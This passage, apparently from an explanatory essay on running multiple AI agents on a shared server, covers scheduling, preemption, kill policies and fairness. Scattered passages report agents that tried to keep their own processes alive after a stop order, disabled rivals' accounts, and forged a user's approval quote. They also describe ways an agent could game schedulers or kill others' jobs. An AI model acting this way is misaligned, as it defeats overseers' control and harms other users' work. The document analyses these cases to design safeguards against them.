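In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but none of them makes progress. Suppose all five philosophers pick up their left forks, find their right forks taken, put the left forks down, wait one turn and try again. Because they all wait the same amount of time, they reach for their left forks again at the same moment, and nobody ever eats. The two agents in Lyu and colleagues' example that kept correcting each other's x and y would also be in a livelock.

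Identical agents are especially prone to this because they do the same thing when they follow the same rule from the same situation. If they all wait for the same fixed time, they collide again later, so something has to make them act differently.

One solution is to wait for a random time and to widen the range after each failure, as early Ethernet networks did when two machines transmitted at once. Suppose A and B collide, and each then picks one of two time slots at random. They pick the same one half the time. If they do, they choose from four slots, and then from eight. The chance that they collide all three times is

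1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64

Agents can use random delays without an arbiter, but it is better for the harness or the lock tool to draw the random number than for the model to pick one. Copies of a model that choose the same branch name may well choose the same "random" delay too. The DPBench prompt that told models to sometimes wait prevented deadlock, so models can break the symmetry themselves to some extent, but they ate less than half as much as they did under the rule based on seat numbers.

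Random waiting also rewards an agent that cheats by retrying immediately, much as Anthropic's job queue rewarded frequent requests. Wait-die and wound-wait avoid both problems. Two tasks never have the same ticket, so one always has the right to go first, and retrying more often doesn't make a task older.

On the example server, the lock service can number the production service and the main branch and refuse requests made out of order. Each job can request all its GPUs at once, or the scheduler can run the banker's test if jobs request more GPUs as they run. For resources that agents discover they need partway through a task, the lock service can issue tickets and apply wound-wait, provided the agents' tools can undo their work.

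## Schedule the agents and interrupt them when needed

A lock service can make sure that only one agent uses a resource at a time, but when several are waiting, something has to choose the next one. A scheduler chooses by a rule, and it can also take a resource back from a job that is still running.

A scheduler gives agents less reason to kill each other's jobs. Suppose agent B finds all the GPUs in use and kills agent A's job. If agents take whatever is free, B gets A's GPUs. But a scheduler would give them to the first job in the queue, which may well be agent C's.

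### Which job goes next

Suppose three jobs reach one GPU at nearly the same moment. The first needs 60 minutes and the other two need 5 each. Under *first come, first served*, they finish after 60, 65 and 70 minutes, an average of 65. If the shorter jobs go first, the three finish after 5, 10 and 70 minutes, an average of about 28. But the scheduler then has to know how long each job will take, and an agent often can't predict that.

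*Round robin* needs no predictions. The jobs take turns in short time slices, so each gets a third of the GPU while all three are running. The short jobs finish after about 15 minutes and the long one after 70, an average of 33, if switching between jobs takes no time.

A *multilevel feedback queue* uses each job's behavior to estimate whether it is short. Every job starts in the top queue. A job that uses up its time slice moves down a level, and the scheduler serves a lower queue only when those above it are empty. With *priorities*, someone has to rank the jobs by importance, and the scheduler runs the most important waiting job first.

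Schedulers can also aim for *fair shares*. The usual version is max-min fairness, which gives an agent that needs less than an equal share all it needs and divides the rest equally among the others. If C needs only 10 of the server's 60 API requests a minute, A and B get 25 each, instead of the 20 they would get under a fixed equal split. Weights can give one user a larger share, as they can with processor time.

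Several of these rules can cause *starvation*, in which a job waits forever because others keep going ahead of it. This happened to A's 6-GPU job when the scheduler always started the smallest job first. The usual remedy is to raise a job's priority the longer it waits, or to move every job back to the top queue from time to time. For A's job, the scheduler must also leave GPUs idle as they come free until it has six, or B's next small job will take them.

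### When an urgent job waits for an unimportant one

When agents have both priorities and locks, routine work can delay urgent work. Suppose C has an urgent repair to make and needs the lock on the production service. B, which has low priority, holds that lock and needs a few more model calls to finish. A has medium priority and sends enough routine requests to use up the whole API allowance. The gateway serves A before B, so B can't finish, and C has to wait for the lock.

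This problem, called *priority inversion*, repeatedly reset the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997, until engineers turned on the standard remedy, *priority inheritance*. While C waits for B's lock, B runs at C's priority, so B's calls go ahead of A's. B then finishes, releases the lock and returns to its original priority.

On the example server, this requires the lock service to send the gateway a list of which agents are waiting for which others. Inheritance can't shorten B's own work, so if B needs another 20 minutes of reasoning, C waits 20 minutes. Inheritance also gives a low-priority agent a reason to keep a lock that higher-priority agents want, so the lock service should still limit how long any agent can hold one.

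### Schedulers built for agents

The kernel in *AIOS* treats a call to a language model like a system call and keeps separate queues for the model, the storage and the tools. If a tool has reached its limit of simultaneous users, the kernel skips to the next request it can serve.

In one test, up to 250 agents solving programming exercises simultaneously shared one copy of Llama-3.1-8b, which could process only one prompt at a time. Without AIOS, agents submitted prompts and tried again whenever the GPU's memory was full.

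| Method | Total time | Average wait | 90% of waits were under |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduler | 152.1 min | 9.8 min | 11.0 min |
| First come, first served | 74.2 min | 3.0 min | 5.0 min |
| Round robin | 77.3 min | 3.2 min | 4.2 min |

Having a queue mattered far more than which rule it followed. Round robin took slightly longer overall because of the switching, but it shortened the longest waits.

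*AgentRM* (She, 2026) draws on over 40,000 GitHub issues about six agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. In one issue, background tasks took every execution slot and blocked a user's message for more than six hours. In another, subagents that had finished their work kept their slots for over 11 minutes. In a third, one runaway loop made so many API calls that the provider rate-limited every agent on the system.

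The AgentRM scheduler has three queues, for users' messages, subagents and background work, and it periodically raises the priority of jobs that have waited long. It slows down requests when a provider signals that a limit is near. Every five seconds it also looks for hung turns, meaning steps that have stalled while holding a slot for more than 30 seconds, and retries or ends them. Simulated workloads gave these results, with first come, first served on the left of each arrow and AgentRM on the right:

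| Test | 95% of delays were under | Requests per minute | Hung turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High load (280 turns, 10% hang) | 640 s → 323 s | 14.6 → 24.5 | 29 → 7 |
| Faulty (63 turns, 30% hang) | 563 s → 78 s | 4.1 → 11.0 | 20 → 5 |
| Burst (30 turns in 3 s, 8% hang) | 50 s → 47 s | 31.8 → 31.9 | 1 → 0 |

The paper's headline figures, 86% lower delays and 168% more throughput, match its results in the faulty test. AgentRM hardly helped in the burst, where the main problem was too many requests at once. A plain priority queue also did no better than first come, first served under high load. So most of the gain seems to come from clearing hung turns, and the simulation assumed that a retry works half the time. As with stale locks, a real scheduler would have to tell a hung agent from one that is thinking. Even with AgentRM, 269 of the 280 turns under high load were delayed by more than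 30 seconds, because a queue can't add capacity.

When Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 Claude Code agents on one API key, three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. Their paper, *HiveMind*, describes a gateway that limits how many requests are in progress at once. The gateway raises the limit slowly while responses are quick and halves it after an error, much as internet connections adjust their speed. It also retries failed requests, so the only effect on the agent is a delay.

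In tests on a mock API with ten or more agents, 72% to 100% of agents failed without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% under HiveMind. When a version of HiveMind only limited simultaneous requests, 82% of agents still failed. Retries mattered most, but the mock agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so a harness that already retries would gain less.

These experiments measured speed and reliability. The agents had exercises to solve or a fixed series of requests to send, and they had nothing to gain by deceiving the scheduler or stopping a competitor. The results are good evidence that a queue prevents accidental failures, but they don't show what agents like those in Anthropic's backend experiment would do if a scheduler made them wait.

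### Fairness over a whole task

A scheduler that treats every request equally can still treat agents unequally, because an agent makes many calls in a row, each dependent on the last, and small delays add up. Schedulers that aim for speed can make this inequality worse. They keep an agent's processed context in GPU memory so that its next call needs less computation, and agents without a place in memory wait longer.

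Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure the result as a slowdown:

slowdown = (running time when shared + time in queues) / running time alone

These times cover only the model calls, not the tools. If an agent's calls would take 10 minutes alone and take 30 on a shared server, its slowdown is 3. That may be fair, because if three agents split one GPU equally throughout, 10 minutes of calls would take each of them 30. Lee and colleagues therefore divide out the effect of the load, which gives this agent a score of 1. If its calls had taken 60 minutes, it would have scored 2.

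The Duru system gives precedence to the agents that have fallen furthest behind. It measures only the delay so far, so it doesn't have to predict how long an agent will run. Duru cut the normalised slowdown at the 99th percentile, which describes the worst-affected agents, by 44% on average. Its throughput ranged from 92% to 127% of that of the systems it was compared with.

### Interrupt a running job

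A queue determines only which agent starts next. If B has begun a three-day training run on 4 GPUs and A's user then submits an urgent job that needs 6, the scheduler can either preempt B or let A wait.

When a high-priority job can't run on the free GPUs, Slurm, a scheduler for computing clusters, looks for lower-priority jobs to stop. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, it simulates removing them one at a time until the new job fits, then reorders the list to avoid stopping more jobs than necessary. Here it has to stop only B's.

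Slurm then warns B's job with SIGTERM, waits for a grace period and kills it with SIGKILL. The grace period is zero unless an administrator changes it. In Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on clusters, the default is 30 seconds, according to *Pod Priority and Preemption* in its documentation.

The job should use that time to write a checkpoint, a saved state it can resume from. If the checkpoint takes two minutes to write, both defaults are too short, and B has to resume from its last regular checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, B loses half an hour of work on average, or 2 GPU-hours across its 4 GPUs. The scheduler doesn't write checkpoints for the job. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, tells its cluster users they are responsible for making sure such jobs can restart.

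Slurm can then cancel the job, put it back in the queue or suspend it. SchedMD's *Ticket 17597* (2023) describes a flaw in requeuing. If a job exited before its grace period ended, Slurm did not count it as preempted and might not requeue it. A job that saved its work and exited promptly was therefore less likely to be requeued than one that waited for SIGKILL.

Suspension needs no checkpoint, because the job stays in memory and later continues from the same point. In SchedMD's example, five small jobs occupy five machines when an urgent job needs three. Slurm suspends three of the small jobs and resumes them when the urgent job ends. However, a suspended job keeps its memory, so the machine needs enough for both jobs. It also keeps its locks. If agent A's urgent job needs a lock held by agent B's suspended job, A's job can't continue, because B can't release the lock while suspended. Suspended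 jobs keep their software licences too, so when an urgent job needs a licence, Slurm cancels or requeues the job holding it instead of suspending it.

Preemption can also recover idle GPUs. *Efficient GPU Utilization With Workload Pre-Emption in AMD Resource Manager* (Katsov, Dillon and Gustafsson, 2026) describes a setting that ends jobs that use less than 10% of their GPU capacity for 15 minutes. By default, AMD's program does this only when another job is waiting. Under separate rules, it returns jobs that exceed their quota to the queue and suspends low-priority jobs.

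If A's job is important but not worth B's lost work, a Kubernetes administrator can create a priority level that moves A's job to the front of the queue without letting it evict other jobs.

### What an agent loses in mid-reasoning

A training job can save nearly everything it needs in one checkpoint, but an agent's state is spread across the conversation so far, the text the model is generating, the files the agent has changed and any commands still running.

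An interrupted agent's text is the easiest part of its state to save. AIOS can pause a model mid-generation, store its output and resume later, and a harness can keep the conversation on disk. Without a saved copy, an interruption can lose a lot of work, since Agyemang and colleagues estimate that one coding session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. The restarted agent also finds half-edited files and no record of the plan behind them.

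Even a perfect copy of the conversation goes out of date. If B resumes after two hours, its leases may have expired and other agents may have changed the files it read. The harness should tell B how long it was paused, so that B checks those files before it acts on them.

Warning the model of an interruption can do harm too. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports "panic" in models told to speed up and "self-doubt" in models given new information partway through their reasoning. Both appeared even in GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly large open model. In math tests on the smaller Qwen3-8B, interrupting at the end of a paragraph worked no better than interrupting at an arbitrary character.

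A scheduler therefore probably gains little by waiting for a natural break in the agent's reasoning. Waiting for the current tool call to finish is more useful, because a partly completed database update is harder to repair than partly written text. The interruption notice should go to the harness, which can save the agent's state without causing the model to cut its reasoning short.

### Can an agent cheat the scheduler?

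Agents can easily overstate how urgent their work is. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an untrusted user on a cluster could give their own work the highest priority and push out everyone else's. Administrators can prevent this with quotas on the high priority levels.

Agents can still fool a scheduler that relies on measurements, though it is harder. In the slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. Under AMD's rule, an agent could do the same to keep a GPU that would otherwise be idle. It could also exploit a feedback queue by splitting a long task into many short requests, each of which starts at the top.

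Ghodsi and colleagues' *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011) offers a more satisfying answer to overstated needs. It extends max-min fairness to several resources at once. A user's *dominant resource* is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and the scheduler tries to equalize those fractions across users.

In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so memory is dominant, at 4/18 or 2/9 of the total per task. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so processors are dominant, at 3/9 or 1/3. If the users run x and y tasks, equal dominant shares mean

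2x/9 = y/3

and the processors run out when x + 3y = 9. The solution is x = 3 and y = 2. User 1 gets two thirds of the memory, and user 2 gets two thirds of the processors.

Suppose user 1 claims to need 6 GB per task. Each task appears to take a third of the memory, so the scheduler allows both users the same number of tasks, and the processors run out at 2.25 tasks each (the method assumes that tasks are divisible). User 1 has extra memory but too few processors to use it, and completes fewer tasks than before. Claiming only 2 GB also leaves user 1 with enough memory for only 2.25 real tasks.

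Ghodsi and colleagues proved that, in general, no user can get a better allocation by lying about what each task needs, a property called *strategy-proofness*. The proof takes any weights as given, so it doesn't cover lies about importance. It also treats the cluster as one big machine. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) shows that if the same 9 processors and 18 GB are divided unevenly between two servers, user 1 may have room for only two tasks.

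The guarantee also assumes that demands stay the same over time, but agents' demands rarely do. A scheduler can take past use into account, so that an agent that had plenty this morning gets less this afternoon. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) shows that users can then gain by lying, but not by much. With a single resource, a lie can increase a user's total by at most half. Users still gain nothing by asking for too much. They would have to understate a need now to get more later, and doing that reliably requires knowing everyone's future demands.

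### An agent that becomes many

The proof does not rule out one user registering as two. If user 1 adds a second identity and truthfully reports the same needs for it, the scheduler equalizes three dominant shares instead of two. User 1's two identities together then run about 4.2 tasks, up from 3, and user 2 drops from 2 tasks to about 1.4.

*Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting* (Tsuruta, Oka et al., 2015) proves that this weakness is unavoidable if every participant is guaranteed an equal share. Two participants who want the same thing get half each. If one of them adds a false name, each name gets a third, so the cheat gets two thirds. A cheat who uses nine names gets 90%.

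If the scheduler divides resources by the number of agents, the agent that delegates most gets the largest share. It may do this without intending to cheat, because launching subagents is a normal way to work, whereas people need some effort and usually some dishonesty to claim extra shares.

The remedy is to allocate shares by something that agents can't multiply. Duru gives one share to each root agent, the one that started the task, and divides it among that agent's subagents. But a user who starts five root agents still gets five shares. On the example server, it would be safer to allocate shares by the user responsible for the work, identified by an account that agents can't create.

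### Who decides what matters

One objection to all these rules is that a scheduler has no information about which work is important. It can measure how long A's job has waited and how many GPUs it uses, but it can't determine whether the job is for a medical model due tomorrow or a forgotten experiment.

Each agent knows more about its own task than the scheduler does, so it can help by reporting a deadline or saying that its job can wait until night. But A doesn't know what B's work is worth to B's user, and it has a reason to exaggerate the value of its own. A separate language model could read all three tasks and rank them impartially, but it would still be weighing one user's interests against another's, which none of the users has authorised it to do.

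Priorities therefore have to come from people, though not all from the same person. The owner of the machine can set each user's share, and each user can rank the jobs within it. If A's user then marks everything as urgent, this delays only that user's own work. Some jobs have to take priority regardless of the shares, such as repairing the production service while customers are locked out. The owner can write a rule for these jobs in advance and restrict who may invoke it, so that an agent can request the higher priority but can't grant it to itself.

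## Decide who may kill a process, and which one

A job interrupted by a scheduler is usually meant to resume. But if the machine runs out of memory or a runaway loop fills the disk, something has to kill a process within seconds, with no time to plan for resuming it. Unless the operator has decided in advance how to choose that process, the choice falls to the kernel's default settings or to whichever agent acts first.

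### The choices in a kill policy

A kill policy is a set of rules for ending processes. It has to settle at least seven things:

- *Who may order a kill.* An agent can end its own processes. To end anyone else's, it should have to ask the supervisor, and limits on signals can enforce this.
- *On what evidence.* The kernel's own measurement of memory use is better evidence than an agent's report that a rival looks stuck. If a kill needs a user's approval, the supervisor should get it directly from the user, since Fable 5.1 once passed such a check with an invented quotation.
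- *Which victim.* The policy can pick the largest process, the least important or the one with the least to lose.
- *How much notice.* A training job may need minutes to save its state, but a machine with no free memory can't wait that long.
- *What to save.* This can include checkpoints, unfinished files and the agent's conversation.
- *What to tell the victim.* A message can give the reason for the kill and say what happens to the job next.
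- *Who can review the kill.* Someone has to be able to find out afterwards whether it was justified.

Linux and Kubernetes already have rules for some of these, mainly the choice of victim and the amount of notice.

### Linux's out-of-memory killer

Linux lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, because most of them never use all they reserve. If memory does run out, a part of the kernel known as the out-of-memory killer gives each process a score and kills the one with the highest. The Linux manual's *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)* describes the score roughly as

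score = 1000 × (memory in use / allowed memory) + adjustment

Memory in use includes swap, which is disk space that serves as extra memory. The adjustment ranges from −1000 to +1000, and −1000 exempts a process entirely. Allowed memory is usually the machine's total memory, but if a control group has reached its own limit, it is that limit instead.

Suppose the example server has 200 GB of memory and every adjustment is 0. The production service uses 80 GB, A's program 70, B's 30 and C's 20. Their scores are 400, 350, 150 and 100, so the kernel kills the production service. If the operator gives the service an adjustment of −500, its score falls below all the others and the kernel kills A's program.

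A may have used the same 70 GB all week while C took the last free 10 GB a moment ago. The score doesn't account for who caused the shortage, how important each job is or how much work would be lost. In the Linux kernel's *oom* change that introduced this formula, the engineer David Rientjes explains that it should be simple and predictable, and should free as much memory as possible. The previous formula counted all the memory that programs had reserved, including memory they weren't using, so the kernel sometimes killed a user's whole desktop environment instead of the program using up the memory.

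That older formula also made processes less likely to be killed if they had run for a long time or used a lot of processor time, according to Arch Linux's *proc pid oom score*. For agents, running time is a poor measure of how much work a kill would lose. Killing a long-running process often loses more work, but killing one that has run for a week and saved its work a minute ago loses little.

Linux has since dropped other exceptions. Hocko (2020) notes in *doc, mm* that processes with root privileges no longer get a 3% discount, and that the kernel no longer kills a victim's child processes instead of the victim.

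Agents may try to change their own scores. According to the Linux manual, an earlier version of the adjustment let any process raise its own chance of being killed, but a process needed a special privilege to lower it. An agent with full root access has that privilege, so it could exempt its own programs and leave its rivals' programs to be killed.

### Eviction in Kubernetes

Kubernetes tries to act before memory runs out. On each machine, a program called the kubelet watches for shortages of memory, disk space and process IDs. When disk space is short, it first deletes things like unused container images. If that isn't enough, it evicts pods, which means it ends all their containers.

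The order of eviction depends mainly on each pod's *request*, the amount of a resource that its owner asked for in advance. According to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, the kubelet first evicts pods that use more memory than they requested, starting with the lowest priority. If priorities are equal, it starts with the pod that exceeds its request by the most. Pods that stay within their requests go last, again starting with the lowest priority.

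Suppose A, B and C run in pods of equal priority:

| Agent | Memory requested | Memory in use | Over its request by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 GB | 70 GB | none |
| B | 10 GB | 30 GB | 20 GB |
| C | 15 GB | 20 GB | 5 GB |

The kubelet evicts B first, whereas Linux's unadjusted score would pick A from these three. The kubelet would evict B before A even if B had the higher priority, because A has stayed within its request. This seems fairer than Linux's rule, since an agent can mostly protect itself by requesting the memory it needs and using no more. But it gives agents a reason to request too much, so the operator should count requests against each user's share, whether or not the agent uses the memory.

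Evicting a small pod may free so little memory that the kubelet soon has to evict another. An administrator can prevent a string of such evictions by setting a minimum amount to recover each time, but the default is zero.

The kubelet checks for shortages every 10 seconds by default, so memory can run out between two checks. The kernel's out-of-memory killer then chooses a process to kill, using score adjustments the kubelet set in advance. Pods whose requests equal their limits get −997, which nearly exempts them, and pods with no requests or limits get +1000.

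An operator whose agent has vanished needs to know why. The guide *Kubernetes pod eviction* distinguishes three cases that look alike on a dashboard. The kernel kills a container that exceeds its own memory limit, the kubelet evicts a pod because the whole machine is short of a resource, and the scheduler removes a pod to make room for a more important one. Raising the memory limit would help only in the first case. The guide also warns that an evicted pod leaves a record, but Kubernetes won't replace the pod unless a controller manages it. If someone started the agent by hand, without a controller, someone has to restart it by hand too.

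### Grace periods and forced kills

Slurm's sequence of SIGTERM, a grace period and SIGKILL is also the usual way to end a process permanently. The shortage determines how long the grace period can be.

Kubernetes has separate settings for shortages that can wait and shortages that need immediate action. With a *soft threshold*, the kubelet acts only after the shortage has lasted for a set time, for example when less than 1.5 GB of memory has been free for 90 seconds. The pod then gets time to exit, up to a maximum that the administrator chooses. If the administrator doesn't set this maximum, the kubelet kills the pod without giving it time to exit. With a *hard threshold*, the kubelet always kills the pod immediately. On Linux, the default hard threshold for memory is about 100 MB free.

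Grace periods are riskier with agents than with ordinary programs. An ordinary program saves its files and exits, but an agent trying to finish its task could use the time to start a script that relaunches it. The agents in the June incident tried to keep their own processes alive.

If an agent is doing damage, the supervisor can freeze its control group instead of giving notice. The frozen processes stay in memory but can't run, so the supervisor can copy the files before it kills the group. The kernel's command for killing a group also kills processes that start while the kill is under way. But a frozen training program can't write its own checkpoint, so giving notice is better when a job is merely in the way.

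Because subagents, commands and database writes can outlive a cancelled task, a stop has to cover more than the agent's main process. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), notes from a podcast for software testers, recommends a sequence from the researchers Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti:

1. Revoke the whole tree of agents.
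2. Cancel the root agent.
3. Cancel its children.
4. Fence the storage.
5. Collect evidence that everything has ended.

Revoking the tree first presumably keeps the subagents from starting new work while the supervisor shuts them down. Fencing the storage blocks writes already on their way, much as fencing tokens block an agent whose lease has expired. According to the notes, Sajjad Khan's program SoundGate also blocks such late writes and adds about a millisecond to each write.

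### What a kill costs an agent

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory coding agents use and what they lose when the kernel kills them. The researchers ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on 111 software tasks from real GitHub projects, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 33 of the same tasks to compare the models. Each agent had its own container with no memory limit, and the researchers recorded its memory use every second.

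The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. The commands it launched, especially test suites, raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the largest spikes lasted only a second or two. In the most extreme case, an agent working on a medical imaging library used 264 MB on average and 4,060 MB at its peak, 15.4 times as much.

A fixed limit works badly for such an agent. If the operator sets the limit at the peak, over 90% of the memory sits idle nearly all the time, but a limit at the average gets the agent killed during its first big test. The kubelet's 10-second checks would miss many of these spikes. Predictions from past use don't help much either, because peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks and was almost unrelated to conversation length.

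Zheng and colleagues identify three drawbacks of killing an agent and restarting it. Restarting is slow, since setting up the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time. The agent also loses the conversation it held in memory. Finally, it may reach a different solution, whereas an ordinary batch job would repeat the calculation it had lost. When the researchers ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and changed the code in a different way each time.

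The group's own summary, eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup* (2026), puts the loss at 5 to 11 minutes of work. That is roughly how long a whole task took, so a kill at a random moment would destroy about half as much. Zheng and colleagues also say that the agent's context cannot be checkpointed. That claim is too strong, because a harness can keep the conversation on disk. But agents now often work for hours, so a kill without a saved copy can destroy far more work than it did in these tests.

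AgentCgroup is a system designed to avoid killing the agent. It puts each shell command in its own control group inside the agent's group. When memory runs short, it first slows down low-priority commands that request more, then freezes them. If it still has to kill something, it can end one command and leave the agent running. An agent can say beforehand that a command will need a lot of memory, but AgentCgroup treats this only as advice and relies on its own measurements.

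To test this, the researchers replayed the recorded memory use of three agents at 50 times the original speed. The agents' peak memory use added up to about 1,233 MB, but they had only 1,100 MB to share. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the two low-priority agents. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority agent took only 2.8% longer.

Delaying a command works here because the spikes are short and memory soon becomes free again. It wouldn't help with two three-day training runs that don't fit in memory together, because a frozen process keeps its memory. The test also used recordings instead of live agents, so it can't show how an agent would react to a delay or a kill.

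### Which job should make way?

Suppose A, B and C hold all 8 GPUs on the example server, and someone submits an urgent job that needs 4. There is no time to save work, so any process killed loses everything it has done since its last checkpoint. The loss in GPU-minutes is the number of GPUs the process holds times the minutes since that checkpoint.

| Victim | GPUs freed | Minutes since last checkpoint | GPU-minutes lost |
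|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| B and C | 4 | – | 110 |

A rule that picks the largest holder kills A, as does a rule that stops as few jobs as possible. Killing B and C interrupts two users instead of one, but it saves 90 GPU-minutes of work.

Now suppose the urgent job belongs to a fourth agent, D, which can kill the others' processes and counts only its own losses. To D, losing 200 GPU-minutes of the others' work is no worse than losing 110. D will kill whichever rival's process is easiest to kill, which might be A's, because one command is enough to get all 4 GPUs. D may not know when the others last saved. The supervisor can find out by checking the times on the checkpoint files, without relying on the agents' word.

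The job that would lose the least work if killed can change within minutes. If all three jobs save once an hour, A will save in 10 minutes. If the urgent job can wait that long, killing A just after it saves would lose almost no work, while killing B and C at that point would lose 150 GPU-minutes.

Advance notice also changes which jobs to stop, and a good notice period can matter more than how cleverly the supervisor chooses. If each job can write a checkpoint in 5 minutes, stopping A uses 4 × 5 = 20 GPU-minutes, and so does stopping B and C. The supervisor might then choose A after all, to interrupt only one user.

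Minimising the loss rewards agents for not saving their work. An agent that never writes a checkpoint soon has more to lose than any other, so the supervisor always kills another agent's process. To prevent this, the operator can cap the unsaved time that counts towards the loss, for example at 30 minutes. A's loss then counts as 120 GPU-minutes and the combined loss of B and C as 80. The victims are the same in this case, but no agent gains further protection by going longer than 30 minutes without saving.

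Because B saves often, killing it always loses little work, so the supervisor could kill it repeatedly and keep it from ever finishing. To prevent this, the supervisor can add a job's earlier losses to its current one. If B has already lost 100 GPU-minutes today, its total is 120. Without the cap, killing B and C then counts as a loss of 210, slightly more than the 200 for killing A, so the supervisor kills A instead.

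This arithmetic doesn't measure what the work is worth, so the supervisor should first apply the priorities people have set and use the expected loss only to choose between jobs of equal priority.

### Would an explanation prevent retaliation?

A process killed by SIGKILL usually leaves exit code 137, whether the signal came from the out-of-memory killer, a supervisor or a rival agent. Kubernetes records more about an eviction, including which resource was scarce and sometimes how far a container had exceeded its request. But an agent inside the evicted pod cannot read the record because it is no longer running, and its replacement may not know where to look.

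After AgentCgroup kills a command for using too much memory, it adds a plain-language message to the command's error output. The message can give the peak memory use and suggest a smaller attempt, such as running fewer tests at once. This is easy when only the command was killed, because the agent reads the message like any other result. If the agent itself was killed, the harness has to save the message and show it to the agent after the restart.

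Explanations might also make retaliation less likely, since agents in both the June incident and the backend experiment misread what was happening to them. An agent told that the machine ran out of memory has no reason to look for an attacker. If it is also told that its job will resume in an hour, it has less to gain from retaliating. This is only an inference from how those agents behaved. Neither case compared agents that got a reason with agents that didn't, and Zheng and colleagues tested their system without live agents.

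An explanation could also make things worse. If the supervisor tells C that its GPUs went to D, C could retaliate against D. Some agents in the backend experiment knew about their rivals and still disabled the rivals' accounts. So I would tell the victim the rule and the consequences for its job, but not who benefited. C's message might read: "An urgent job needed 4 GPUs at 14:00, and yours was among the jobs with the least to lose. Your 13:15 checkpoint is intact. Your job is next in the queue, and your user can ask for a review."

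The users and the operator need a fuller record for that review. It should show who requested and approved the kill, which rule applied, the measurements, which other processes could have been killed and how much work was lost. In an emergency, the review has to come after the kill, and the reviewer should be someone who gained nothing from it. The review can't restore C's 45 minutes of work, but the operator can move C's job to the front of the queue or give its user extra GPU time. The records may also show that D submits an "urgent" job every morning.

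### What developers require of a model told to stop

AI developers have begun to write down how their models should respond to being stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. The draft bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It should guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Researchers have also tested whether models comply when told to stop, and the results vary by model.

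A grace period is safer when the model follows a rule against resisting shutdown, because it will use the time to save its work and not to escape. But that rule covers only the model's own shutdown. An agent could obey every order to stop and still kill another agent's training run to take its GPUs, so operators need a separate rule against that.

Agents also have to be able to tell the supervisor's orders from a rival's messages. If agents had to obey a request to stop from anyone, D could empty the server by sending one message to A, B and C.

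An agent may sincerely agree to stop while background scripts it started keep running. When the grace period ends, the supervisor should therefore kill everything left in the agent's control group, whether or not the agent agreed to stop.

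## Settle conflicting instructions

Suppose agent A's user wants the production service in Rust, and agent B's user wants it in Go. Locks, queues and kill policies can all work as intended and still fail to settle this dispute. Starting at 10:00, the agents could take turns replacing each other's version, with one installation an hour. The deployment program would allow each installation because the agent has seen the version it is replacing.

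By 17:30, the service has changed language eight times. Each agent has had four turns, neither has waited long, and no log contains an error. A faster scheduler would only make the language change more often, and CoAgent's ranking would pick a language arbitrarily.

The operator can stop the cycle by forbidding agents to replace a version installed for another user unless the service's owner approves. The deployment program can enforce this by comparing account names, without interpreting either task. But under this rule alone, whichever agent installs first keeps its version in place, so someone still has to choose between Rust, Go and the original Python.

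The person who settles the conflict needs authority over the service. A's user can give up on Rust but can't cancel B's instructions, and B's user is in the same position. The server's operator may not have the authority either, because running a machine is different from owning the software on it. The operator should therefore record an owner and a deputy for each shared resource in advance.

### Five ways to decide

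The owner can decide personally or let something else decide. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Who or what decides | Speed | Knowledge | Legitimacy towards the users | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents, by negotiation | Minutes to hours | Each knows its own task and hears about the other's | Weak, unless both users agreed to be bound | A deal that the users would reject |
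| A leader among the agents | Minutes | An outline of every task | Good if the users or the owner appointed it | Poor ranking, especially in large teams |
| A separate arbiter agent | Seconds to minutes | Its policies and what the agents report | Depends on who wrote its policies | No agent calls it, or it guesses |
| Written priorities | Immediate | Only what their author foresaw | Good if the author has authority over both tasks | No rule fits the case |
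| A person | Minutes to a day | Can question both users | Best, if the person owns the resource | Slow, or approves without reading |

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways to serve several people who share a resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, received everyone's requests, or each person had an agent and the agents could message one another. The researchers ran 77 scenarios on up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually 20 times each, in four simulated environments:

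- *API key*: 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- *Merge queue*: four developers each want a fix merged before a release freeze, but there is no time to test them all.
- *Clinic*: urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar, so an agent has to move routine patients and rebook them.
- *Personal assistant*: 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

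Most of this is contention, since no request directly contradicts another. But some users have to lose, and as with A and B, the question is who may choose which ones. This question already arises outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order.

The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the results in three of them were:

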